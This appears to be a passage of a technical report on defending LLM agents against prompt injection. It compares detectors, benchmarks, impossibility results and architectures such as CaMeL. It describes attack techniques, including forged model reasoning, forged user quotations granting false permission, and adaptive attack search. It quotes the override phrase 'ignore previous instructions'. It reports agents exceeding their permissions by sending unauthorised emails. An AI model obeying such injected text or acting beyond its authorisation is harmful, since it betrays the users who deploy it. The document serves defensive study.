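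This attack is more realistic than most test cases, because the user's request had nothing to do with the harmful email. OpenAI reports that its attacking model could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies human testers had missed. The attacking model can see the agent's private reasoning. Outsiders cannot, but they need only one attack that the internal search has not found.

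OpenAI gave no attack success rate for Atlas before or after the training, so its account shows that the process finds real weaknesses but not how many remain. Google reported that the best calendar attack still succeeded almost every time after its comparable training of Gemini 2.5. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, to read its confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions such as dealing with all their email.

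### Detectors that inspect incoming text

The simplest detectors check each tool result before the agent reads it. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, estimates the probability that a text is an attack, and the program blocks the text if the estimate passes a threshold. PromptArmor uses a general language model to find the injection, which ordinary code then deletes. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares these defences and its own with fixed prompts on AgentDojo. The second column below gives the result for the most successful of four fixed attacks on GPT-4o.

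| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive search | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | 32.1% | 99% | 77.3% |
| Sandwiching | 21.8% | 95% | 82.5% |
| PromptGuard | 35.7% | 94% | 71.1% |
| Data Sentinel | 36.7% | Not tested | 36.6% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 93% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 83% | 79.4% |

Sandwiching stopped more of the fixed attacks than PromptGuard or Data Sentinel, without reducing utility. The adaptive column probably reports results for a different model, since its figures for the older defences match those for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the twelve-defence study.

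Nguyen and colleagues found a similar order on INFUSE attacks and tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. Without a defence, 58.2% of the attacks succeeded. With two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, the rate was still about 44%. A fixed warning, repeated after every tool result, reduced it to 14.3%. This comparison is a little unfair to detectors, because both classifiers were built for chat safety, not agents, and some defences ran on fewer tasks than others. The warning was also tested only against fixed attacks. It raised utility on two models and lowered it by 16.9 percentage points on another.

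False alarms explain much of the lost utility in the table. If a detector blocks a genuine invoice, the purchasing assistant cannot pay it. In He and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the detector PIGuard cut the average attack success rate from 16.89% to 0.85%, but also cut utility from 57.61% to 34.78%. These studies measure false alarms only indirectly, through the tasks that fail. The results also vary with the set-up. Data Sentinel cut GPT-4o's utility by more than half in one study, but cut Gemini's by only about 6.5 percentage points in the other.

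Even a low false alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Out of 100,000 emails, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. Staff who review the alarms may soon stop looking carefully.

### DataFilter and the cleaned text

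DataFilter is a separate 8-billion-parameter model that removes injections from untrusted text, so the system doesn't have to choose between blocking a whole email and letting it through. It receives the user's request along with the text, and the agent reads only the cleaned version.

To train it, Wang and colleagues took about 19,000 pairs of requests and harmless texts from a public collection. They kept each original pair and made three more versions by inserting an instruction from another pair, using a different style of attack each time. If u is the request, x the text with the injection and x_clean the text without it, the training minimises

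L = −log p(x_clean | u, x),

which makes the filter more likely to reproduce the harmless text exactly. Early versions sometimes invented an ending after they deleted an injection. The researchers corrected this by cutting some of the training texts short, so that the filter learned to stop wherever its input stopped.

The filter needs the user's request because harmless text, such as an AgentDojo email that is a to-do list, also contains commands. A version that did not receive the request reduced the success rate of every AgentDojo attack to 0%, but it did so by deleting anything that looked like an instruction. The final version reduced utility on AgentDojo by only 2 percentage points, and its estimated extra running time was 4.0% with GPT-5.1 and 17.5% with GPT-4o. The filter works poorly when the user's message is very long, so developers may have to extract the request for it.

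An attacker can give the filter instructions, because the filter is a language model. Wang and colleagues wrote injections that told DataFilter to treat the hostile instruction as clean data, and at most 1.0% of them worked. But the automated search succeeded in 83% of cases. Some of the injections it produced presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, which is also how attackers get past sandwiching.

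Filtering incoming text helps protect an agent that writes its own prompts, because a command that DataFilter removes from an email cannot later reach the plan, the sub-agent or the memory entry. But the false account number from the earlier example would probably get through, since the filter has to leave in the bank details that a payment needs.

### AttriGuard and the cause of a tool call

AttriGuard leaves the incoming text alone and checks what the agent does after reading it. If the agent would make the same tool call when the email had less power to steer it, the call probably serves the user's request. If the call disappears, the email probably caused it. He and colleagues define the influence of the tool results on a call c as

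CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where p(c) is the probability of the call given the real tool results, and p₀(c) is the probability given versions that still contain the facts but no longer steer the agent. Suppose the assistant would forward the mailbox with probability 0.9 after reading the real email and 0.01 after reading the weakened one. The influence is then log 90, or about 4.5. If the two probabilities for paying the invoice are 0.9 and 0.8, the influence is only about 0.1.

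Commercial models do not reveal these probabilities for every possible call, so AttriGuard uses a practical substitute:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the program holds it back.
2. A second model rewrites the tool results. It turns structured data into prose and changes "You should send the report" to a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
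3. The agent runs the same step again with its own earlier actions unchanged and the rewritten results in place of the originals.
4. The program looks for the same call in the second run. If the tool matches but the details differ, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.
5. The program carries out the call if it survives this test. Otherwise it blocks the call and warns the agent.

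On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of four fixed attacks to 0% on both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Utility rose from 57.61% to 67.39% on Gemini and fell from 59.78% to 54.35% on Llama. Each task took about three times as long. In the Travel environment, Llama's utility fell by roughly 20%, which He and colleagues attribute to long tasks of up to 18 tool calls. Every legitimate call has to pass the test, so if each had an independent 1% chance of failing, an 18-call task would have about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm.

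AttriGuard also did well against an adaptive search that used a description of the defence and feedback from its decisions. With up to 200 attempts per case, the search succeeded in four of 61 cases on Gemini and six of 61 on Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini did not change the result. The same search got past MELON in 82% of cases, so it was not a weak attack. But it got past MetaSecAlign in only 24.59%, far below the 96% in the twelve-defence study, so a stronger search might also do better against AttriGuard. In every successful case, the attacker's goal was to make the agent visit a certain website, and it was enough to mention that more information was available there.

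These results exclude the kind of case most relevant to the purchasing assistant. He et al. removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either because the attack needed no tool call or because the user had let outside content decide the action. An employee who asks the assistant to pay an invoice comes close to the second case. The rewritten email would still give 5521 as the account number, so the second run would propose the same payment and the defence would allow it.

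The second run has another weak point in agents that write plans, because it repeats the agent's earlier output word for word and rewrites only the tool results. If the agent has already copied an attacker's instruction into its plan, both runs contain the copy, and the harmful call may appear in both. This follows from the design, but the successful attacks that He and colleagues describe did not use this weakness.

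### How current models do on INFUSE

The figures for DataFilter, AttriGuard and training on failures all come from the people who developed them. INFUSE is an independent test, because its researchers are at Vanderbilt University and did not build the models they tested. It has 40 tasks, such as repairing software or organising files, and 56 attacks, such as stealing passwords or creating an administrator account. The agent can run any command on an isolated computer, and the injected text is placed where the agent is likely to look, including in file names and error messages.

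The researchers wrote the attacks by hand, did not adapt them to any model, and ran each suitable combination of task and attack once. A language model judged whether the agent had acted on the injection, and ordinary code separately checked for traces of the attack, such as a stolen file. The table shows results for some of the newer models without added defences.

| Model | Attack runs | Hijacked, by the judge | Traces found by code | User tasks completed, without and with attacks |
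|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,599 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% → 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% → 52.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 1,599 | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% → 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,599 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% → 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 94 | 20.2% | 16.0% | 32.5% → 18.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1,599 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% → 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 599 | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% → 69.3% |

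The average over all 19 models was 19.6% by the judge and 15.4% by code. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading Sonnet's 3.2%, apparently the best result, as resistance, because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step, carried it out and then finished the user's task, so the user would have seen a completed job.

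The judge missed 24 of 60 hijacked runs in a sample checked by people, although the sample deliberately included many difficult cases. The code can make the opposite error, counting an agent's normal work as a hijacking because it happens to resemble an attack. GPT-5.4's true rate could therefore be above or below 12.6%.

The program around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Of 456 combinations in which an attack had succeeded, only 102 succeeded again when the researchers repeated them in two commercial programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because the test included only attacks that had worked the first time, but the table's rates still do not carry over directly to commercial products.

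The makers of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 have since released newer models, which may do better. INFUSE gives no strong reason to assume so, since GPT-5 was hijacked about three times as often as the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Human attackers also remain a problem. In a 2026 public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues and cited by Nguyen and colleagues, people produced over 8,000 successful attacks and succeeded against all 13 models, some of which had their makers' defences in place.

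### When a low rate may be enough

A model that resists all but a few attacks may be good enough for many uses. An assistant that meets ten hostile emails a year, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 10% chance of being hijacked that year. That risk is tolerable if the assistant can only write summaries for someone who will check them, but much harder to accept if it can empty a bank account. OpenAI's approach is reasonable where some risk is tolerable, because it aims to make attacks rarer and more difficult.

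Training also has an advantage over fixed wording when an agent writes its own prompts. The delimiters around an email don't carry over into the agent's summary of it, but a trained model's resistance applies to every call, including the one that writes the summary. The best evidence is the canary study's text relay, where the two Claude models kept the injection out of memory and delimiters failed to protect GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. However, the study did not compare the same model with and without special training.

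The advantage is smaller for methods that mark off trusted instructions with a separator or a separate role, because the program has to put the agent's plan on one side or the other. If it puts the plan with the trusted instructions, any injected text in the plan becomes trusted too. Training on an agent's own failures should carry over better, because the model learns to recognise a harmful action without relying on a separator or role. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent don't test this directly, because they place their injections in tool results. In the MemGhost tests, MetaSecAlign still saved the attacker's false statement in about half the cases.

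A low attack success rate also applies only to the attacks tested. AttriGuard blocked each fixed attack in all 882 of its AgentDojo cases. If those cases were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate for similar attacks was below about 0.34%, since (1 − 0.0034)⁸⁸² is roughly 0.05. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, and the adaptive search succeeded in 7% to 10% of its cases.

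## Could any defence guarantee that an agent ignores injected text?

No known defence guarantees that an agent will ignore injected text. For some attacks, ignoring the text would be the wrong goal, because the agent needs information from an email that may be deceiving it. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, has a fix that works for every input, but language models have no equivalent. Developers can still guarantee that an agent cannot take certain actions, even if the attacker's text deceives it completely.

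### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a company's staff look up invoices by typing a supplier's name, and a program pastes the name into a line of SQL:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Acme'`

An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

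`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = '' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every supplier's invoices.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database parses the command before it uses the name, so whatever an attacker types cannot change the command's structure and is treated only as a supplier name to look up. This is guaranteed if the database software works correctly and the developer uses placeholders in every query. Developers do not always use them, and in 2024 two US agencies were still urging software makers to eliminate SQL injection flaws.

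A prompt resembles a database query with user input pasted into it. Unlike placeholders, the markers that separate the user's message from an email are tokens in the same sequence as the email, and the model has only learned in training how to treat them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that the comparison with SQL misleads experienced security staff. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training, detectors and markers are attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix as complete as parameterised queries are for SQL injection.

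Hostile text can also reach an agent through its memory. This resembles second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores hostile text safely but a later query pastes it into a command. Developers can prevent that by using placeholders in the later query, but they have no similar way to stop an old memory entry from acting as an instruction when an agent reads it.

David C recommends that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a confused deputy that they cannot fully fix, and limit its powers with ordinary code. One simple rule is that a model reading text from a stranger should have only the privileges the developer would give that stranger.

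### How models recognise who is speaking

The post argues from how language models work in general. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the missing boundary inside actual models. They trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to estimate from a model's internal values which role the model assigns to each token. The training data was the same web text wrapped in the markers for each of five roles, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

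They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's own reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% without any markers. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The model seemed to identify its reasoning by writing style, which an attacker can imitate.

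Ye and colleagues exploited this by adding forged reasoning to a web page that an agent had to summarise. The page also contained an instruction to upload a file of secrets. Without the forgery, the attack worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. With the forgery, it worked between 56% and 70% of the time on all the models. In tests with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Rewording the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

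The probes also predicted whether ordinary injections would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to steal data from agents, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but the rewording test gives some evidence that style is a cause. The experiments explain why markers fail on these models, but they don't rule out building a model that tracks roles reliably.

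### False permission instead of a hidden command

Even a model that always identified the writer of each sentence correctly could accept false information. The purchasing assistant might correctly identify "Our account is now 5521" as a statement from an email and still treat it as true. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they stop a supplier's name from being run as a command but do not check whether an account number is correct.

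Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that such deception will become more important as models learn to resist obvious commands. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If this is true, the agent should process the refund, so a defence that stops the email from having any influence would block a legitimate request.

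A real attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025, used a similar claim. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces the email, which discusses a company restructuring and claims that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to process employee profiles. The email combines this false permission with an instruction on where to submit an employee's details. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI compares detecting such emails to detecting lies, often without the necessary context.

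Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse these attacks with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. In this theory, the norms of the setting determine whether sharing information is appropriate. For example, a doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend to an agent's actions.

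| Parameter | Question about the agent's action | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of account 5521 |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company and the genuine supplier |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A payment to a new account |
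| Transmission principle | Under what authority would the agent act? | The employee's request to deal with the invoice |

An attacker can falsify one of these parameters, for example by forging the finance director's approval. The attacker can also argue that the action is reasonable without falsifying any parameter, perhaps by claiming that a delay would harm the company. A third problem arises when a message contains two requests and the agent applies one request's permission to the other.

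The framework also covers older attacks. A fake system message misstates who sent it, and an attacker who writes "ignore previous instructions" claims authority they don't have. The framework is flexible enough to describe almost any attack once it is known, so the case for it depends on whether it helps researchers find new ones.

### Emails that differ in one clause

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair differing in a single clause. In a pair about a supplier agreement, one email claims that company rules have already authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine.

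They tested Meta's detector PromptGuard and its successor on both versions. AUROC, a common measure of such classifiers, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. PromptGuard's AUROC was 0.43 and its successor's was 0.59.

These detectors were therefore nearly useless against false claims of permission, but Meta had not trained them to recognise such claims. Another classifier might learn to spot claims of permission. It still could not tell from the email alone whether a claim was true, so it would also flag genuine approvals.

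The researchers next gave the emails to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and to MetaSecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist injection. In half the tests, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have sent any email. In the other half, the user asked it to reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false permission | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, false permission |
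|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

MetaSecAlign sent far more unauthorised emails than the original model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training dealt with recognisable injection patterns, or was based on the assumption that outside content should never lead to an action. That assumption would conflict with their system prompt, which let the assistant act on the user's instructions, trusted policies and common communication norms.

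The false permission itself added only three or four percentage points to the rate of unauthorised emails. Most of those emails were sent because the model failed to keep to the user's request, which also happened with neutral emails. The experiment is better evidence that injection training doesn't teach a model the limits of its task than that the added clause was a strong attack.

In another test, both models were instructed to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections written by people and to report anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email. But Llama reported 89.8% of the injections and MetaSecAlign only 54.6%, so a user of the trained model would have received fewer warnings.

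### Forging the user's own words

The unaltered emails succeeded against a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in only one in 150 cases (0.67%). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then used the same model as an attacker to revise the emails, with access to the assistant's system prompt. After each attempt, a judging model explained whether the assistant had treated the claimed permission as the user's own. The attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 emails in each of 150 scenarios, and it succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

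In one scenario, a user called Michelle asks for a summary of new messages about staff training. The original email claims that a colleague has cleared her assistant to send acknowledgements. The assistant tells Michelle that it has received no such permission from her and sends nothing. The attacker then makes three attempts:

1. It adds a forged earlier message in which Michelle mentions that her assistant handles routine acknowledgements. The assistant accepts the quotation as hers and offers to reply, but waits for her approval.
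2. It broadens the forged permission to cover standard HR matters. The assistant decides that a compliance record is too formal for this and leaves the reply to Michelle.
3. It makes the forged message refer specifically to training confirmations, and adds that other departments have already replied. The assistant sends the confirmation.

The last email works because the assistant treats a quotation inside an outsider's email as Michelle's own instruction, even though the email contains no command to the assistant.

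The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so persistence explains only part of the high success rate. The attacker's instructions had recommended from the start that it forge a message from the user. The best emails also worked on other models without further changes. Gemini 3 Pro sent the unauthorised reply in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

Two features of the test favoured the attacker. The system prompt instructed the assistant to send emails without the user's approval whenever it judged this appropriate. The requested replies were also mostly routine, such as confirming attendance, so the 96.7% does not measure how likely Sonnet would be to pay a stranger.

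Attacks that used only persuasion were less reliable. They rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but reached a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2. In one successful case, the email included a finished reply and a remark that an assistant should simply handle this kind of thing. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the 79.0% with caution because the attacking model sometimes broke its rules by inventing a permission.

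Agents also exceeded their permissions when nobody was trying to deceive them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Stating the limit clearly helped a great deal, but no attacker was trying to get round it.

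### When a genuine and a false email look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a theorem about such cases. Suppose the purchasing assistant is in one of two situations. In w⁺, the supplier has changed banks, and paying the new account is appropriate. In w⁻, an attacker has sent the same email, and paying is inappropriate. Let O(w) be everything the assistant observes in situation w, including its memory and the results of any checks. The theorem assumes that O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

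Let π(o) be the probability that the assistant pays after observing o. The theorem states that

π(O(w⁻)) + [1 − π(O(w⁺))] = 1.

The first term is the probability that the assistant pays in the attack, and the second is the probability that it blocks the genuine payment. To prove the equation, call the shared observation o and let p = π(o). The assistant can base its decision only on o, so it pays with probability p in both situations, and the sum is p + (1 − p) = 1.

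If p = 0.3, the assistant pays the attacker 30% of the time and blocks the genuine supplier 70% of the time. Reducing either error increases the other by the same amount, and at least one must be 50% or more. This also applies to a more intelligent model and to a human clerk with the same information.

The best value of p depends on how common attacks are and what each error costs, so the theorem alone does not give it. Suppose one in 1,000 of these identical-looking emails is an attack, a false payment costs $50,000 and blocking a genuine one costs $20. The expected cost per email is then $50 if the agent always pays, about $20 if it always blocks and about $29 if p = 0.3. Because the expected cost is linear in p, a random choice can never cost less than the better of the two fixed rules.

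The result applies only where indistinguishable situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not proved that they exist in every deployment. A trusted check can separate the two situations. If the company keeps a list of verified supplier accounts and the supplier's new account is on it, the assistant observes a match in w⁺ and no match in w⁻. It can then always pay in w⁺ and never in w⁻, which reduces both errors to zero. In Michelle's case, a program could search her sent mail for the quoted message.

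The check must use evidence that the attacker can't forge, so it can't rely on a memory entry copied from the false email. Someone also has to confirm that a change of bank is genuine before adding the new account to the list. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a more general check, which allows an action that changes something only if a complete chain of harmless causes supports it. The paper reports a better balance of security and utility than existing defences. However, tracing a claim to its source doesn't always show whether the claim is true.

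Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent an unlimited range of claims and each verification method covers only some of them. This prediction is plausible but is not part of the proof.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a different impossibility result, for programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It assumes that the program rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves safe prompts unchanged, and that the space of prompts is connected, so that one can move gradually from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The program must leave safe prompts unchanged right up to the border of safety, and because its rewriting has no sudden jumps, it must also leave some prompt on the border unchanged. Under further conditions, some prompts beyond the border remain unsafe after rewriting. The result doesn't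 cover systems that reject or redirect a prompt, as many detectors do.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Guaranteeing that a model is never misled is very different from guaranteeing that a misled model cannot take certain actions. The first would require proving that the model responds appropriately to every text an attacker could write. Nobody knows how to prove this for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. The proof would also need a precise definition of "appropriate". If an agent cannot distinguish an injected instruction from a genuine request, it could avoid being misled only by refusing genuine requests as well.

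The second guarantee covers every output y that the model could produce. Suppose ordinary code carries out a payment only if the account in y is on the approved list. Then no output can cause a payment to an unlisted account. This holds regardless of why the model produced y, so it doesn't depend on the first guarantee. It does assume that every payment goes through this code, that the attacker cannot change the list and that the code works correctly.

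The guarantee covers only what the rule restricts. A misled assistant could still pay a listed supplier twice or pay too much, unless other rules limit the number and size of payments. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to deceive the worker occasionally, so its computer system caps the refund amount. A false refund can still go through, but the cap limits the loss.

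For some agents, the rule itself is hard to write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that web agents often act through individual clicks and keystrokes. "Do not pay unlisted accounts" is a clear rule for a payment tool, but a program that receives only a click's screen position may be unable to determine whether the click makes a payment.

### A proof that assumes the model obeys

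*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee of the second kind for leaks of private data. The proof uses a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. In the paper's model, a trusted planner fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, as in CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich. Code called a monitor decides whether to allow each tool call.

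Dongol lets the attacker choose which texts the language model will treat as instructions and when it will obey them, rather than assuming that the model resists injection. Dongol then compares the attacked agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The attacked agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever the attacker can tell two possible values of the user's private data apart, some input to the reference agent would also reveal the difference.

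This comparison allows for information that the agent is supposed to share. If a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who obtains the calendar through an injection learns nothing that a genuine request wouldn't have revealed. The injection causes a leak only if it also obtains something that a meeting request would not, such as a password reset code.

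In a simple example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages. An injected instruction makes it fetch an address containing the account number, which reveals the number to the attacker. A rule in the monitor, called a fence, prevents this by withdrawing the web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The model may still obey the injection and attempt the call, but the monitor silently denies it.

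Dongol's fence theorem generalises this to every plan. At the first untrusted read, the monitor must withdraw every tool that an injection could call, and never restore it. In the proof, the reference agent waits whenever the attacked agent makes an injected call. The monitor denies the call, so the attacker sees nothing, and both agents then continue with the same step of the plan. The attacker therefore receives only messages that the reference agent would also have sent.

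If the agent reads the email first and doesn't withdraw its sending tool until just before it looks up a secret, an injected call can still send private data that was already in its memory. Withdrawing the tool before the agent first reads untrusted text prevents this.

The theorem also assumes that each injection is a single tool call, that the model's schedule for obeying injections does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker cannot see denied calls or exact timing. Without these conditions, some leaks reappear. For example, an injection that can change a stored value may alter what the plan itself later sends.

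The fence also makes the agent less useful, because an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message cannot reply to it. The definition of security does not count this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Even a monitor that denied every call would be perfectly secure by this definition.

The purchasing assistant falls outside the theorem for two reasons. Dongol's proof covers only data leaks, and paying the wrong account is harmful even if it leaks no data. The assistant also chooses its next tool call after reading each result, so it has no fixed plan to compare with.

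## Does it help to fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted content?

Fixing the plan first helps because injected text can no longer add actions to it. But an attacker can still change the values those actions use, such as the account number in a payment. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, also protects those values by tracking where each one came from and checking it before every tool call. In later tests it stopped nearly every attack, but agents using it completed noticeably fewer legitimate tasks. By mid-2026, commercial software used parts of these designs, but not a complete one.

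### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a few prepared actions. A shop's chatbot, for example, might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. The model never receives the results, so text injected into them cannot influence it. However, developers have to foresee every useful action, and the model cannot interpret the results.

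In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. It can later choose what to put into those calls, but it cannot add or replace any. This stops an email from making the agent forward the mailbox if forwarding is not on the list. The agent also cannot adapt to a legitimate surprise, such as an invoice that turns out to be on a website.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which has no dangerous tools and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, a malicious file may be wrongly counted as an invoice but cannot affect how the agent treats the other files. The pattern works only for tasks that divide into independent pieces.

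In the dual-model pattern, one model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools. An injection can change the second model's answer but cannot make it call a tool. The pattern requires more model calls and a more complicated program.

Code-then-execute goes further by having the planning model write a complete program. The program can contain loops and conditions, which makes it more flexible than a list of calls. Untrusted text can still change the values the program processes, and the model has to write code in advance for every situation the program must handle.

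Context minimisation removes text from the model's context once it has served its purpose, and mainly protects against injections in the user's own message. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an injection to get a large discount. The program turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message, and lets the model write its reply from the query's results. The model still decides how to present the offer but no longer has the injection in its context. Because the whole message is deleted, the reply may also miss something the customer legitimately asked for.

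Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, and their ten case studies show how much a strict combination can reduce an agent's usefulness. In the safest design they consider for a programming agent, a model without tools converts outside code and documentation into formal descriptions, with limits such as 30 characters for a function name. This conversion would probably remove any injection, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

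### Why a fixed plan leaves the arguments open

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the weakness of plan-then-execute with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant commits to two calls:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The address comes from the user's request, so a malicious calendar entry cannot change it or add a second email. But the assistant fills in the blank in the message after it reads the calendar, so the entry can alter anything written there.

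The plan fixes which tools the agent calls and in what order (its control flow), but not how information moves from one call into the arguments of another (its data flow). For the schedule, the damage is probably limited to a strange email. The purchasing assistant is at greater risk because its plan already includes a payment, so an attacker only needs to change the account number.

An attacker can misuse even a short list of harmless-looking tools. In another case study, an assistant that organises files has committed to using only a search command and a move command. Injected text could still make it search for confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

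### Willison's two models

The dual-model pattern comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He calls the planning model privileged and the reading model quarantined, and assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

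1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the real text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user sees the summary.

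The privileged model handles the names of the variables and never reads their contents. Willison allows an exception for answers that code can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

Willison described his own proposal as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection is lost if a single programming mistake passes raw text to the privileged model.

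CaMeL's developers later pointed out a different weakness. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so anyone who can write in the notes can make it return their own address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though its plan is correct and it never read the hostile text.

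### The purchasing assistant under CaMeL

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) keeps the two models but adds an interpreter, a program that carries out code one line at a time. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, based on the version of Google DeepMind's paper available in April 2025.

The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. It receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but nothing the tools return. CaMeL's interpreter runs the plan and attaches a capability to every value, which is a tag that records where the value came from and who may read it. If the program computes one value from another, the new value inherits the old one's tags. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the tags against a set of rules. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the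 design, these rules are Python functions that the interpreter evaluates just before the call.

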